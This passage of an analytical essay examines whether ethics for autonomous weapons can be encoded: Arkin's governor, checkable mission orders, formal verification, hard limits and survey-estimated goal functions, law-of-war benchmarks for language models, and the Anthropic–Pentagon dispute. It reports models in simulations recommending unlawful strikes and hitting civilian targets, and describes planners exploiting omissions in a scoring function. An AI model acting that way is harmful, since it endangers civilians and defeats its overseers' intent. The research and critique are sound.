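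These scenarios showed that the program could apply its rules, but they left out most of what makes the decision difficult. They assumed that the drone had already identified its targets correctly, which Arkin's team acknowledged was a major assumption. The team also invented the weapon statistics and the table of acceptable harm. The program had an instruction for enemies who surrender, but neither scenario used it.

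Arkin's governor relies on a value judgement made by the people who filled in its table. They decided that a target of priority 2 could justify a few civilian deaths, and the governor only looked up the answer. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) concludes that no known ethical governor could work out whether an attack is proportionate.

Rules about places are more promising. In October 2015 an American attack hit a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* argues that a drone of Arkin's design would not have fired at the hospital by itself, because its rules would have included the coordinates of protected buildings. This is plausible if somebody loads the right coordinates and the drone accurately locates its target. A human operator could still override the restriction on firing.

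It isn't clear that any military has adopted the governor. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the Pentagon intended to use it, because researchers get "little or no feedback" after handing in a project.

### Mission orders that a computer can check

The governor checks an attack just before the robot makes it. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (2017), Brutzman, Blais and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School in California propose doing much of the checking before launch. They write mission orders in a form that both officers and vehicles can read. The orders can include no-fly zones, time limits and actions that require a human's permission. For instance, the brigade might tell its swarm to search one valley for 30 minutes, stay 500 metres from the clinic and ask before firing.

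A mission is a chart of goals, each of which can end in success, failure or "constraint". A constraint can mean that continuing would be unethical, time has run out, or the vehicle can't tell whether it has succeeded. The chart specifies what to do next in each case. In one example, an uncrewed submarine has to search an area, take a sample, search another area, meet a second vehicle and return. It must also keep 1,000 metres away from shipping lanes or stay at least 20 metres deep. A simpler version that allows only success and failure can unfold in 18 ways, so an officer could go through them all before launch.

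A computer then checks the orders twice. One check confirms that they follow the required format. The other compares them with an ontology, a formal description of how goals, permissions, constraints and the vehicle's abilities fit together. This comparison could reveal, for example, that a submarine has orders to avoid ships at a distance beyond its sensors' range.

The main chart contains no loops, so the mission must eventually end. Searching an area requires loops, however, and nobody can test every way a search might go. A time limit turns an endless search into a failure, and the chart already has an instruction for failure.

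Brutzman and colleagues want one legally responsible person to understand and approve the orders. Their scheme does not ask a machine to reason about ethics, which makes it more modest than Arkin's and probably easier to trust. But the checks only establish that orders are clear, consistent and possible to carry out, so a clear order to attack a hospital would pass unless somebody had included a rule against it.

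The evidence for the method comes mainly from simulations. Starting in the 1990s, the group also tested navigation and mission control on two small uncrewed submarines at sea, but it had not yet added ethical constraints. A later report, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, applies the method to four naval scenarios of increasing difficulty.

### What a proof guarantees

A program that obeys its rules in 1,000 test situations might still break them in the next one. Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a program has a precisely defined property in every case. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a version called model checking of programs, in which a tool analyses every possible execution of the actual program.

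This method suits software that keeps explicit records of its beliefs, desires and intentions. Researchers used it on ETHAN, a program that makes ethical decisions in exceptional circumstances, and tested the program on a simulated aircraft's choices. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a planner sends ETHAN several plans, each labelled with the ethical principles it would violate. ETHAN ranks the plans using a policy people wrote in advance. The researchers used model checking to verify that ETHAN chose a plan that violated a principle only when all the other available plans were worse.

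"Worse" here means worse according to the policy, and the proof also assumes that the labels are correct. If a plan would hit a hospital but the planner doesn't label it that way, ETHAN can choose it without breaking any rule. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives a simple example of a property that a tool can check, which is that a robot will eventually believe it has reached its destination. That belief could be wrong. An engineer could similarly prove that a drone never fires when it believes a hospital is within 300 metres, but the proof wouldn't protect patients if the drone's camera system misidentified the hospital as a warehouse.

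Such a proof would still be useful, because after a wrongful attack investigators could rule out one possible cause and concentrate on the sensors, the labels or the policy. Nallur also objects that verification assumes the designers foresaw the context in which the machine would operate. That assumption is reasonable for a gun on a ship but poor for a drone in a city.

Fixed rules also have a mathematical limit. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) imagine a suspicious engineer who delivers software for controlling railway points. A robot guard with the complete source code must release her if the software is safe, and detain her if it could ever send a train down a track where people are working. A right answer always exists, but no program can find it in every case.

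The proof uses Alan Turing's halting problem. Suppose a program H could always determine whether any other program would eventually stop. Somebody could then write a program D that takes a program's code, uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code, and does the opposite. When D is given its own code, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist. A similar argument shows that no program can always determine whether a particular instruction in another program will ever run.

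This result should worry a defence ministry that buys complicated software from a supplier it doesn't trust, because no tool can reliably find every hidden instruction in every possible program. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, as they did with ETHAN. An army could insist on software simple enough to check, much as Brutzman and colleagues keep loops out of their main chart. Englert and colleagues also don't claim that a human guard would do better than the robot.

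### Missing rules and conflicting rules

As the TNO researchers object, nobody can write a rule for every situation, and rules sometimes conflict.

One reply to the first objection is that a weapon can hold its fire whenever no rule fits the situation. Arkin's governor does this if no order requires an attack. But a missing prohibition is more dangerous than a missing order. Suppose the brigade's orders require attacks on enemy convoys, and a convoy stops beside a refugee camp that appeared overnight. If no prohibition covers the camp, the governor will move on to estimating damage, and the refugees' lives will depend on whether the sensors have detected them. Holding fire can also lead to deaths, as it would if the vehicle in the village were about to launch rockets at civilians.

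A better reply is to use rule-based weapons only for jobs that need few rules. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* accepts that the first objection limits where Arkin's design could work. It gives the example of the British Brimstone missile, which in autonomous mode needs to tell tanks from passenger vehicles within a set area. A checkpoint sentry would need to make much finer distinctions. The restriction is sensible, but it excludes some of the missions for which Arkin expected robots to be most humane, such as clearing buildings.

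The article also proposes supplementing the rules with machine learning, so that a robot would acquire moral habits somewhat as a child does. Arkin objects that people could not reliably predict what such a robot would do or reconstruct its reasons. The article responds that people are also unpredictable and often invent their reasons afterwards. That is true, but adding learned habits gives up the main advantage of rules, which is that people can read and check them.

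Designers can resolve conflicts between rules by ranking them. The governor puts every prohibition above every obligation, and ETHAN's policy ranks the possible violations. A strict ranking always favours the higher rule, regardless of how much is at stake. A prohibition on damaging a historic church would override an obligation to stop an attack on 1,000 people, even if the only damage were one broken window. Where amounts matter, the TNO researchers seem right that someone has to make a trade-off.

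Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, a paper from the US military academy at West Point, identifies further difficulties: the rules are of many kinds, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them requires reasoning about the situation as a whole. A goal function has much the same problem, because its terms need definitions too.

### Combining hard limits with weights

Elands and colleagues mention a compromise in which engineers program some rules, such as the rules of engagement, as red lines and leave the remaining choices to the goal function. They accept that the system may then choose a plan with a lower score. In return, they expect people to trust the system more and understand its behaviour more quickly.

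In the rocket example, suppose the rules of engagement forbid any plan with more than 0.1 expected civilian deaths. The system first discards the plans that exceed this limit and then chooses the best of the rest:

| Plan | Expected civilian deaths | Allowed? | Score at *w* = 4 | Score at *w* = 10 if the commander gives 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 0.5 | No | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Wait | 0.05 | Yes | 5.8 | 11.5 |
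| Break off | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |

At *w* = 4, the system would have chosen to strike without the limit. With the limit it waits, which scores 7.0 − 5.8 = 1.2 points lower. In the last column, the commander has doubled the value of stopping the threat. This would lead to a strike without the limit, but the limit rules out the strike however many points it scores. A hard limit therefore prevents a commander from undoing the legislature's choice in this way.

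It also creates new problems, such as deciding which deaths to count. Suppose again that the rockets would kill two civilians if nobody stopped the vehicle. The expected deaths from all causes are then 0.7 for striking, 0.85 for waiting and 2 for breaking off. If the limit counts only deaths that the brigade causes, it makes the system wait, although striking would lead to fewer deaths overall. If it counts every death, it forbids all three plans, and the system would need a rule for choosing the least bad one. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that researchers have verified programs that do this.

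A limit on each attack also lets small risks add up. If the limit is 0.1 expected civilian deaths, ten attacks with 0.09 each would all pass, but together they would kill almost one civilian on average. A limit for the whole mission would fix this. Both kinds of limit, like the weights, depend on the accuracy of the software's estimates. A strike that could kill three civilians would pass the 0.1 limit only if the software put the chance of this at 1 in 30 or less. An estimate of 1 in 20 would block the strike and 1 in 40 would allow it, and nobody could easily tell during a battle which was right. Hard limits therefore probably work best for things that are easy to verify, such as places and times.

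The most detailed attempt to turn the law of war into such a system comes from Amsterdam. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, start from NATO's targeting procedure and express three legal tests in a form that a machine could apply:

- if several targets offer a similar military advantage, choose the one whose attack would do less harm to civilians;
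- reject any attack whose civilian harm is excessive for its military advantage, with a ratio *p* marking the boundary;
- among the remaining options, choose the one with the most military advantage per unit of civilian harm.

If the commander's points measure military advantage in the rocket example, striking earns 9 points for 0.5 expected deaths, or 18 points per death. Waiting earns 6 points for 0.05 expected deaths, or 120 points per death. The last test would therefore favour waiting, without using *w*. Used alone, the test would also favour plans that achieve almost nothing at almost no risk, but the commander can set minimum goals in the model. If the commander required at least 7 points, only the strike would qualify, and it would be lawful only if 18 points per death were acceptable under *p*.

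Zurek and colleagues want to write the legal tests as explicit rules that people can examine afterwards, and to use machine learning for tasks such as classifying situations. They admit that reasonable commanders could disagree about, for example, whether to bomb an enemy headquarters meeting in a museum or a hotel. Whoever chose *p* would settle a question that the law leaves to a commander's judgement.

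### Recent tests with language models

Some researchers are still developing explicit methods. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), for instance, uses Petri nets, a type of mathematical diagram, to check models of ethical decisions. But much of the recent testing is about whether language models have already learned the rules and follow them.

AI models answer questions about military rules fairly well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The models' reported average scores ranged from 81% to 95%. However, one question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer only restates the rule that the harm must not be excessive. A model can get this right without being able to judge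 whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

Applying the rules is harder. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, asking them to recommend a course of action. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the relevant decisions, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, did so in 31%. Compressing the small model reduced its score to 7.5%. This matters for drones, which may have to run small models on board in case of jamming. Companies have released stronger models since the tests in early 2026. Three of the nine models also served as judges, using checklists from legal experts, so their scores may be somewhat generous.

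Li and colleagues found that models that recognised the relevant legal constraints more often also complied more often. They conclude that most violations came from failing to notice that a rule applied. Drinkall tested three older models in 90 simulated crises and found that every model chose some civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90.

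These results are a good reason to keep hard limits in a separate program instead of relying on a language model to retain them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a weapon may have to act without communications, so the limits would also need to be on board. A list of protected coordinates could have prevented some of the attacks on protected sites, which made up 27% of the violations in WARBENCH. It would have done little to prevent disproportionate force, which made up 38%, unless someone had also specified in the program how much harm was too much.

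## Can a society's values be written as a function?

Someone has to specify how much harm is too much, and the TNO researchers want a legislature to do it in numbers. Their proposal assumes that people's values are consistent enough to fit a formula, and that a machine following the formula would usually choose what people want. The closest evidence comes from the ethical goal function for automated vehicles, which Leon Kester of TNO and three colleagues estimated from people's choices.

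### An ethical goal function for cars

Gros and colleagues recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, most of them students aged 18 to 24, and excluded two after checks on whether participants were paying attention. Each participant read 24 short descriptions of a car in a dilemma and chose between two actions, or chose that the car should do nothing. The descriptions varied in six attributes, each with four levels:

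- physical harm, from none to death;
- psychological harm, from none to lasting trauma;
- the victim's responsibility for the danger, from running into the road without looking to being pushed;
- the victim's age, on the principle that everyone deserves the chance of a full life;
- the legality of the car's action, from obeying every rule to running a red light;
- environmental harm.

Most of the list came from an earlier study, *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025), which started with principles from medical ethics, asked 100 people how relevant 11 attributes were, and invited them to suggest others. Environmental harm was one of the suggestions. Here students stood in for the people a legislature or similar body would appoint to represent society in a real application.

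The function works in two stages. If one option involves death or severe injury and the other involves at most a minor injury, the car always takes the less harmful option. Otherwise it compares the options by adding up weights. The researchers based the first stage on a pilot study in which physical harm outweighed everything else. Nobody in the main experiment had to choose between serious and minor harm.

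To find the weights for the second stage, they used a multinomial logit model. It assumes that each option has a score U, the sum of its weights, and that people usually but not always choose the option with the higher score. With two options, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is 73%. A computer then searches for the weights that make the participants' actual choices most likely. The researchers estimated one set of weights for life-threatening situations and another for less serious ones. These are some of the results:

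| Feature | Weight in life-threatening situations | Weight in less serious situations |
|---|---|---|
| Death | −0.70 | – |
| Severe injury | +0.45 | – |
| Minor injury | – | −0.03 |
| No injury | – | +1.09 |
| Lasting trauma | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| Victim not responsible, on a crossing | −1.89 | −0.72 |
| Victim aged 20 to 49 | −1.77 | −0.63 |
| Victim a child | −1.30 | −0.80 |
| Car briefly enters a bus lane | −1.71 | −0.58 |
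| Car speeds | −1.24 | −0.65 |
| Car runs a red light | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| Major environmental damage | −0.60 | −1.00 |

Only differences within a column matter, so the positive weight for severe injury just means that participants preferred it to death. Most of the pattern makes sense. For example, participants were less willing to harm someone on a crossing than someone who had run into the road.

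But suppose a car can either briefly enter a bus lane and severely injure a pedestrian, or stay legally in its own lane and kill him. With everything else equal, the weights give the first option a score of 0.45 − 1.71 = −1.26 and the second −0.70, so the car would kill him. The participants are very unlikely to have wanted this, since all of them said that a car should always consider physical harm, while only 13% said so about legality.

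This probably happened because the data could not separate the weights properly. In the life-threatening model, 13 pairs of weights had correlations above 0.8, so an error in one could hide an error in another. The researchers then dropped or merged several weights and tested predictions with the simpler models, which may not produce the bus-lane result. Still, a legislator could read the table above and approve every line without noticing the combined effect of two of them.

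The simpler models correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions when tested on answers the researchers had set aside. Guessing would get 50%. The paper also reports a strong fit for the original models, with rho-squared values of 0.43 and 0.46. However, rho-squared here compares a model with random choice among all three options, and participants chose the third, having the car do nothing, only 3.4% of the time. Part of the apparent fit therefore comes from predicting that few participants would choose that option.

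The model's score of 64% may be fairly close to the best that any single function could do for these students, because they disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.29. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. If answers split about evenly between the two actions overall, an alpha of 0.29 means that a function that always picked the most popular answer to each question would have predicted only about 65% to 77% of the answers. A larger sample wouldn't change that limit much.

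### From traffic to war

An army could use the same method by listing what matters in an attack, asking people to choose between plans and estimating the weights from their choices. The two stages also show how designers might combine a hard limit with weighted values.

The weights themselves are of little use to an army, since none of the six attributes is military advantage. The car's function also treats legality as one consideration among several, so a plan can make up for breaking the law by scoring well on the others. That may be acceptable when the law concerns a bus lane, but not when it prohibits attacking civilians.

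The first stage is a bigger problem. A car can put avoiding serious harm above everything else, because doing so usually means only braking or arriving late. An army that always chose the plan with the least serious physical harm would hardly ever attack. In war, somebody has to decide how much serious harm a military aim is worth. In the rocket example, *w* expressed that judgment, but the Dutch experiment left it out.

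The students also knew what each action would lead to, whereas a commander has only probabilities. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* describes experiments in which people's choices depended on the risks to both the driver and the pedestrians. When participants were asked how much danger to pedestrians would justify endangering the driver, their answers rose linearly with the driver's risk. This is encouraging because a function could easily include a linear relationship. But researchers would have to measure the relationship for attacks instead of assuming that people multiply harm by probability.

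People may also judge a death more harshly if a machine caused it. *Death by automation* (Huang, Van Cranenburgh and Chorus, 2020), an attempt to replicate a 2017 Dutch experiment, reports that the original participants gave deaths caused by software bugs in automated cars about four times the weight of deaths caused by conventional cars. A legislature that applied the same ratio to weapons would prefer soldiers who killed three civilians to a machine that killed one. Many supporters of a ban would accept that result, and the ratio would undermine the humanitarian case for the machines.

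Finally, the people who choose the weights for cars are also pedestrians, so they share the risk. Most citizens who choose the weights for a weapon will never be near one when it is used, and the foreign civilians who will be near it have no vote on the weights.

### A commander's judgement

Many lawyers would object that proportionality is a matter of judgement rather than calculation. The value of destroying one radar depends on the rest of the battle, and a function gives a single answer with more precision than the law has.

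Defenders can reply that a commander also limits how many civilian lives he will risk for a target, even if he never writes the limit down. Suppose that on Monday he risks the lives of five civilians to destroy a radar, and on Tuesday he refuses to risk two for an identical one. It would be fair to ask him what had changed. He might answer that the first radar was guiding missiles towards a city, in which case the function should take account of that too.

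This reply works for each reason that somebody has thought of. The lawyers argue that the list never ends, and that a new reason may arise during an attack, when nobody can add it to the function.

Aliman and Kester would impose legal rules as constraints on the function. That could work for the rule against killing prisoners, but applying the rule of proportionality requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so that constraint would need weights of its own. A number is probably most defensible as a ceiling. A legislature could set a level of harm that no reasonable commander would accept for a given kind of target, and leave everything below it to judgement.

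### Lives against money

Another objection is that some values have no common scale. Most people would find it absurd to ask how many shells a child's life is worth. Psychologists use the term taboo trade-off for giving up something sacred, such as a life, in exchange for something ordinary, such as money or time. Trading one life against another is painful but not taboo in this sense. A commander's goal function could include both kinds of trade-off, because it might weigh civilian deaths against soldiers' deaths and against ammunition.

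*Taboo trade-off aversion* (Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people will accept more deaths or injuries to save money or time. The researchers asked 99 Dutch car commuters to support or oppose 16 national transport plans. Each plan would raise or lower car tax by €300 a year, daily travel time by 20 minutes, serious injuries by 100 a year and road deaths by five a year. The researchers then compared an ordinary model of these choices with one that penalised any plan that made such a trade.

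The penalty was 0.44 points, almost as large as the penalty for 20 extra minutes of travel. But including it barely improved the model's fit, and its statistical significance was borderline. On average, participants also gave more weight to €300 of tax than to five deaths, so they did trade lives against money, even if they may have disliked doing so.

A larger study found a stronger effect. In *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025) asked 708 Dutch adults to choose between health insurance policies that differed in the monthly premium and the number of patients who would die. A standard model without penalties for taboo trade-offs estimated that the average participant would pay €1.98 a month to save 1,000 lives. With the penalties added, the estimate fell to €0.57, but participants would pay a further €20.26 a month to avoid a policy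 that lowered premiums and let more patients die. In a second experiment, on organ transplants, with 691 people, the average penalty was not statistically significant.

So people can compare lives with money when a survey asks them to, but the same answers gave values for a life that differed by a factor of about 3.5, depending on whether the formula included moral discomfort. In the rocket example, a smaller change, by a factor of 2.5 (raising *w* from 4 to 10), was enough to change the decision. A legislature would have to decide whether the discomfort is a value that a weapon should respect or just an unpleasant feeling about answering the question.

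The wording of a survey also matters, because whoever writes the questionnaire for a weapon could change whom it kills. Chorus and colleagues describe work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock on a plan that would spend less on cleaning up hazardous waste and save 200 lives instead of 400. Between 35% and 72% of respondents agreed with the plan, depending on how the question presented it.

Forcing people to choose may also make them report preferences they don't have. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) gives the example of someone who must save either 1,000 strangers or his mother. He may care deeply about both the number of lives saved and his family, and have no settled way of ranking them. If he has to pick one in a survey, his answer may be arbitrary, but the analyst will still treat it as a preference. In simulations, letting people say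 they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn what they valued. Gros and colleagues let participants choose for the car to do nothing, but that is also a decision with consequences, so it can't show how many participants were torn.

Defenders can fairly reply that the brigade must either strike or not, even if the values at stake have no common scale. But then the weight reflects somebody's decision rather than a value people already held. That seems a good reason for elected representatives to choose the weight openly, using surveys only as advice.

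### One function for many people

Aliman and Kester propose a way to combine the values of a whole population. People first agree on a list of measurable features that may count, and on how they will later judge whether the function works. Each person then divides one unit of weight among the features. The total is

U_total(s, a, s') = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is a group of related features, such as different kinds of harm to civilians, and wᵢⁿ is the weight that person n gives that group. The function fᵢⁿ describes how the score changes as the harm grows. One person may think a tenth death is as bad as the first, while another thinks it is worse. People don't have to agree on the weights or the functions, as long as they accept the list of features and the method of adding up.

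The result can depend on how the legislature combines their answers, though. Suppose 60 out of 100 citizens want each civilian death to subtract 4 points, and the other 40 want it to subtract 15. In the original rocket example, the system waits if *w* is above 6.67. If the legislature used the average, *w* would be 8.4 and the system would wait, although most citizens would have chosen to strike. If it used the median, *w* would be 4 and the system would strike, against the wishes of the other 40.

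Real disagreement can be wider than this. Smeele and colleagues sorted their insurance respondents into three groups, which would pay €0.17, €0.43 and €2.98 a month to save 1,000 lives. The highest figure is more than 17 times the lowest, so an average would describe none of the groups well.

The usual reply is that democracies pass laws despite disagreement. Gros and colleagues make this comparison and suggest finding groups that largely agree and giving each group its own function. A weapon could then find each plan's lowest score from any group and choose the plan for which that score is highest. In the example with 100 citizens, striking would score 7.0 for the majority and 1.5 for the minority, and waiting would score 5.8 and 5.25, so the weapon would wait. This rule protects minorities, but it gives a lot of power to any small group with extreme views.

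The democratic reply seems convincing for citizens. People who lose a vote on speed limits can still accept the result, because they took part and may win next time. But the reply fails for the villagers beside the rocket launcher, who have no vote, and changing how citizens' votes are counted can't fix that.

### Copying people the army already trusts

An army could avoid averaging by matching a machine to particular people. DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment for difficult decisions with no single right answer. Because two experienced leaders may respond differently to the same situation, researchers measure how a trusted person tends to decide, build software with the same tendencies, and calculate an alignment score for how closely the two match. The programme defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision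 to the software, according to Turek in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*.

Its first phase was about battlefield triage, or deciding which casualties to treat first. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes test scenarios for this work in which each answer shows a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion, fairness or moral desert. A developer can tell a language model to decide like someone very averse to risk, then check whether it picks the matching answer. *ALIGN* (2025) presents a tool for selecting an attribute and comparing how different models respond.

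The reported results are positive, but they come from organisations in the programme. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that the company's software matched human decision-makers on several attributes in the first phase and did better than baseline models. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay from the contractor that evaluates the programme, reports that closer alignment predicts more trust and that alignment on several attributes predicts delegation. The second phase began in April 2025 and concerns delegation with no human in the loop. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) explains that this phase also covers cybersecurity, where software may have to balance keeping data secret against keeping a system available.

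This suggests that software can imitate some of the ways people make value judgements, but it doesn't show that the judgements are good. A commander who cares little about foreign civilians would presumably trust a machine that ranked lives as he does. Triage is also an easier case than an attack, because everyone involved is trying to save lives and nobody has to weigh a patient's life against the value of destroying a bridge.

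A separate DARPA programme, ASIMOV, aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to deal with it. If these benchmarks worked, an army could use a goal function in easy cases and leave hard ones to people. But deciding what makes a case hard is partly a value judgement too.

### What the function leaves out

A system can follow a goal too literally, a failure called perverse instantiation, if its score omits something that matters. Suppose a legislature's scoring function subtracts points only for civilians who die during an attack. To drive enemy troops out of a town, a planning system might then destroy the town's water pumps instead of bombing a barracks beside a school, because deaths from dirty water three weeks later would not lower its score. Better planning software would make this more likely, since it can search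 more plans and find the odd ones that score well.

Aliman and Kester respond with the law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics, the study of control systems. Under this law, a system can cope with varied situations only if it has enough different responses. They therefore propose including more of what people care about in the function, such as how observers feel about an act.

A function that describes a society's values has to include a lot. Only 19% of participants in the car experiment thought its six attributes completely covered what a car should consider, and 33% said they did not. But each new attribute adds weights to estimate, and the researchers already had trouble separating the existing ones. A function may therefore have to leave a lot out for researchers to measure it well.

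Some values also concern the whole pattern of decisions. Citizens might not want their army to place nearly all the danger on one ethnic minority. Each attack could look acceptable by itself, so survey questions about single attacks would never reveal this wish. Flanigan and Si show that standard methods can miss such priorities entirely, and they suggest asking people about them directly. A designer could then add a record of earlier attacks to the situation *s*, so that the function could take them into account when scoring the next one.

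Hard limits can deal with things that people foresee the function will omit, such as attacks on water supplies. To guard against omissions they don't foresee, an army could restrict the planner to familiar kinds of plan, but this would give up some of the speed and inventiveness that made the software attractive.

### Publication or secrecy

An enemy could exploit a published function by creating situations where it gives a bad answer. Aliman and Kester distinguish this from fooling the system's sensors, which better cameras could help to prevent.

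Keeping the weights secret would make the function harder to exploit, but perhaps not for long. An enemy could estimate them from the army's decisions to strike or hold back, much as the Dutch researchers estimated weights from their students' answers. This would be easier with a machine that always applies the same formula than with a dozen inconsistent commanders. In the original rocket example, an enemy who knew the system's other numbers would need to see it wait only once to learn that *w* was at least 6.67.

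Secrecy would also prevent the public inspection that makes the scheme attractive. A legislature could compromise by publishing the list of features, the hard limits and the method, and letting only a committee and the courts see the weights. Citizens would then know that foreign civilians counted for something but not how much. Voters would have at least as much oversight as they have of most military secrets, but much less than the TNO researchers promise.

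### Revising the function

The proposed answer to many of these problems is to keep correcting the function. Gros and colleagues describe a "socio-technological feedback loop" with four connected parts:

- in governance, public authorities set the legal and moral limits;
- in design, researchers turn the public's values into rules and weights;
- in development, engineers build the system and test it against them;
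- in operation, people use the system, and what happens leads to changes in the other three parts.

The researchers next want to show people the car's decisions in simulations, explain the reasons for them, and revise the function if people object. In 2024, Kester and others proposed a similar feedback loop for military AI.

Aliman and Kester also suggest letting people experience possible future events through film or virtual reality, and recording how pleasant or unpleasant they feel from moment to moment. But the medium can affect how people judge these events. Gros (2026), in *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, reports that immersive presentations make people reason more about outcomes. More feedback can't settle whether text or video reveals what society really values, so someone would have to decide.

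The loop would help most with omissions, because people often recognise a missing value once they see a bad decision. The first round would probably correct the bus-lane result. Regular revision would also make an enemy's estimates outdated. It would do little about values that have no common scale, and it would not by itself reconcile groups that disagree.

It would also work less well in war than in traffic. Car crashes happen at home, where the police investigate and victims can complain. Attacks often happen abroad, the footage is secret, and the survivors have no way to take part in the next revision.

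It is also hard to decide how often the legislature should revise the function. With yearly revisions, a weapon could repeat the same mistake for months. With weekly revisions, the weights may follow public anger after each enemy atrocity, even though one of Arkin's main reasons for wanting machines was that they don't get angry. A legislature could reduce this danger by letting increases in civilian protection take effect at once and delaying any reductions.

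### A possible test

An experiment could test whether a function makes acceptable decisions at least as often as commanders do. To anyone deciding whether to use such a function, this matters more than whether lives and military advantage share a common scale, which no experiment can prove. The experiment would have little earlier research to build on. Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found little empirical research even on how the public and the military perceive responsibility for these weapons.

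A good test might go like this:

1. Citizens, legislators and officers choose between plans of attack with stated probabilities. They can say that they are undecided, and they answer some questions again months later, to show how stable their values are.
2. Researchers estimate a function from the answers, and a group of legislators amends and approves it. Nobody may change it after that.
3. Critics who know the weights write cases designed to make the function fail. The researchers mix these with cases based on past attacks.
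4. The function and experienced commanders each choose a plan for every case from the same information, with the commanders under realistic time pressure.
5. A panel judges the choices at leisure, without knowing which came from the function. It includes military lawyers, officers from several countries and civilians who have lived through attacks.

The main result would be the share of choices that the panel found unacceptable. If the function did no worse than the commanders even on the critics' cases, it would be hard to argue that values are too complex to write down for practical purposes. If it did well on past attacks but badly on the critics' cases, an army would have reason to use it only where an enemy could not arrange the situation. If the panel members disagreed so often that neither the function nor the commanders could satisfy them, the legislature would have to choose between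 competing values, even with better measurement.

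## Are the systems reliable enough?

Some people object to autonomous weapons only because they think today's software makes too many mistakes, and better software could change their minds. The best-known case is Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. In February 2026 it refused to let the US military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and within two weeks the two sides were in court.

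### Anthropic's refusal

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

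On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Without proper oversight, he wrote, such weapons would lack the critical judgement of trained troops, and the guardrails they need don't exist yet. But he called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and conceded that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He said that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

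Amodei's objection is much narrower than Heyns's. A weapon with an excellent record would resolve most of Amodei's concerns but none of Heyns's.

The refusal was also mainly about future uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) identifies no public evidence, as of April, that the Pentagon was using Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. A drone that recognises tanks usually carries a small program that labels objects in pictures. A model like Claude would more likely plan the mission or direct many drones at once. Both kinds of software can fail, but a good record for one is weak evidence that the other is reliable.

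### The Pentagon's answer

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Congress passes the laws, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, so a company should not add its own policies. He called this "not democratic" in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Michael also wanted guardrails, but ones suited to military work. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on 24 February that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department.

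Michael also objected that nobody could list the acceptable uses in advance. In one example he gave the company, reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, the United States might have 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator might not be able to make out the target. By his account, Anthropic offered an exception for that case, then another for drone swarms. Michael replied that he couldn't predict everything the military might do with AI over the next 20 years.

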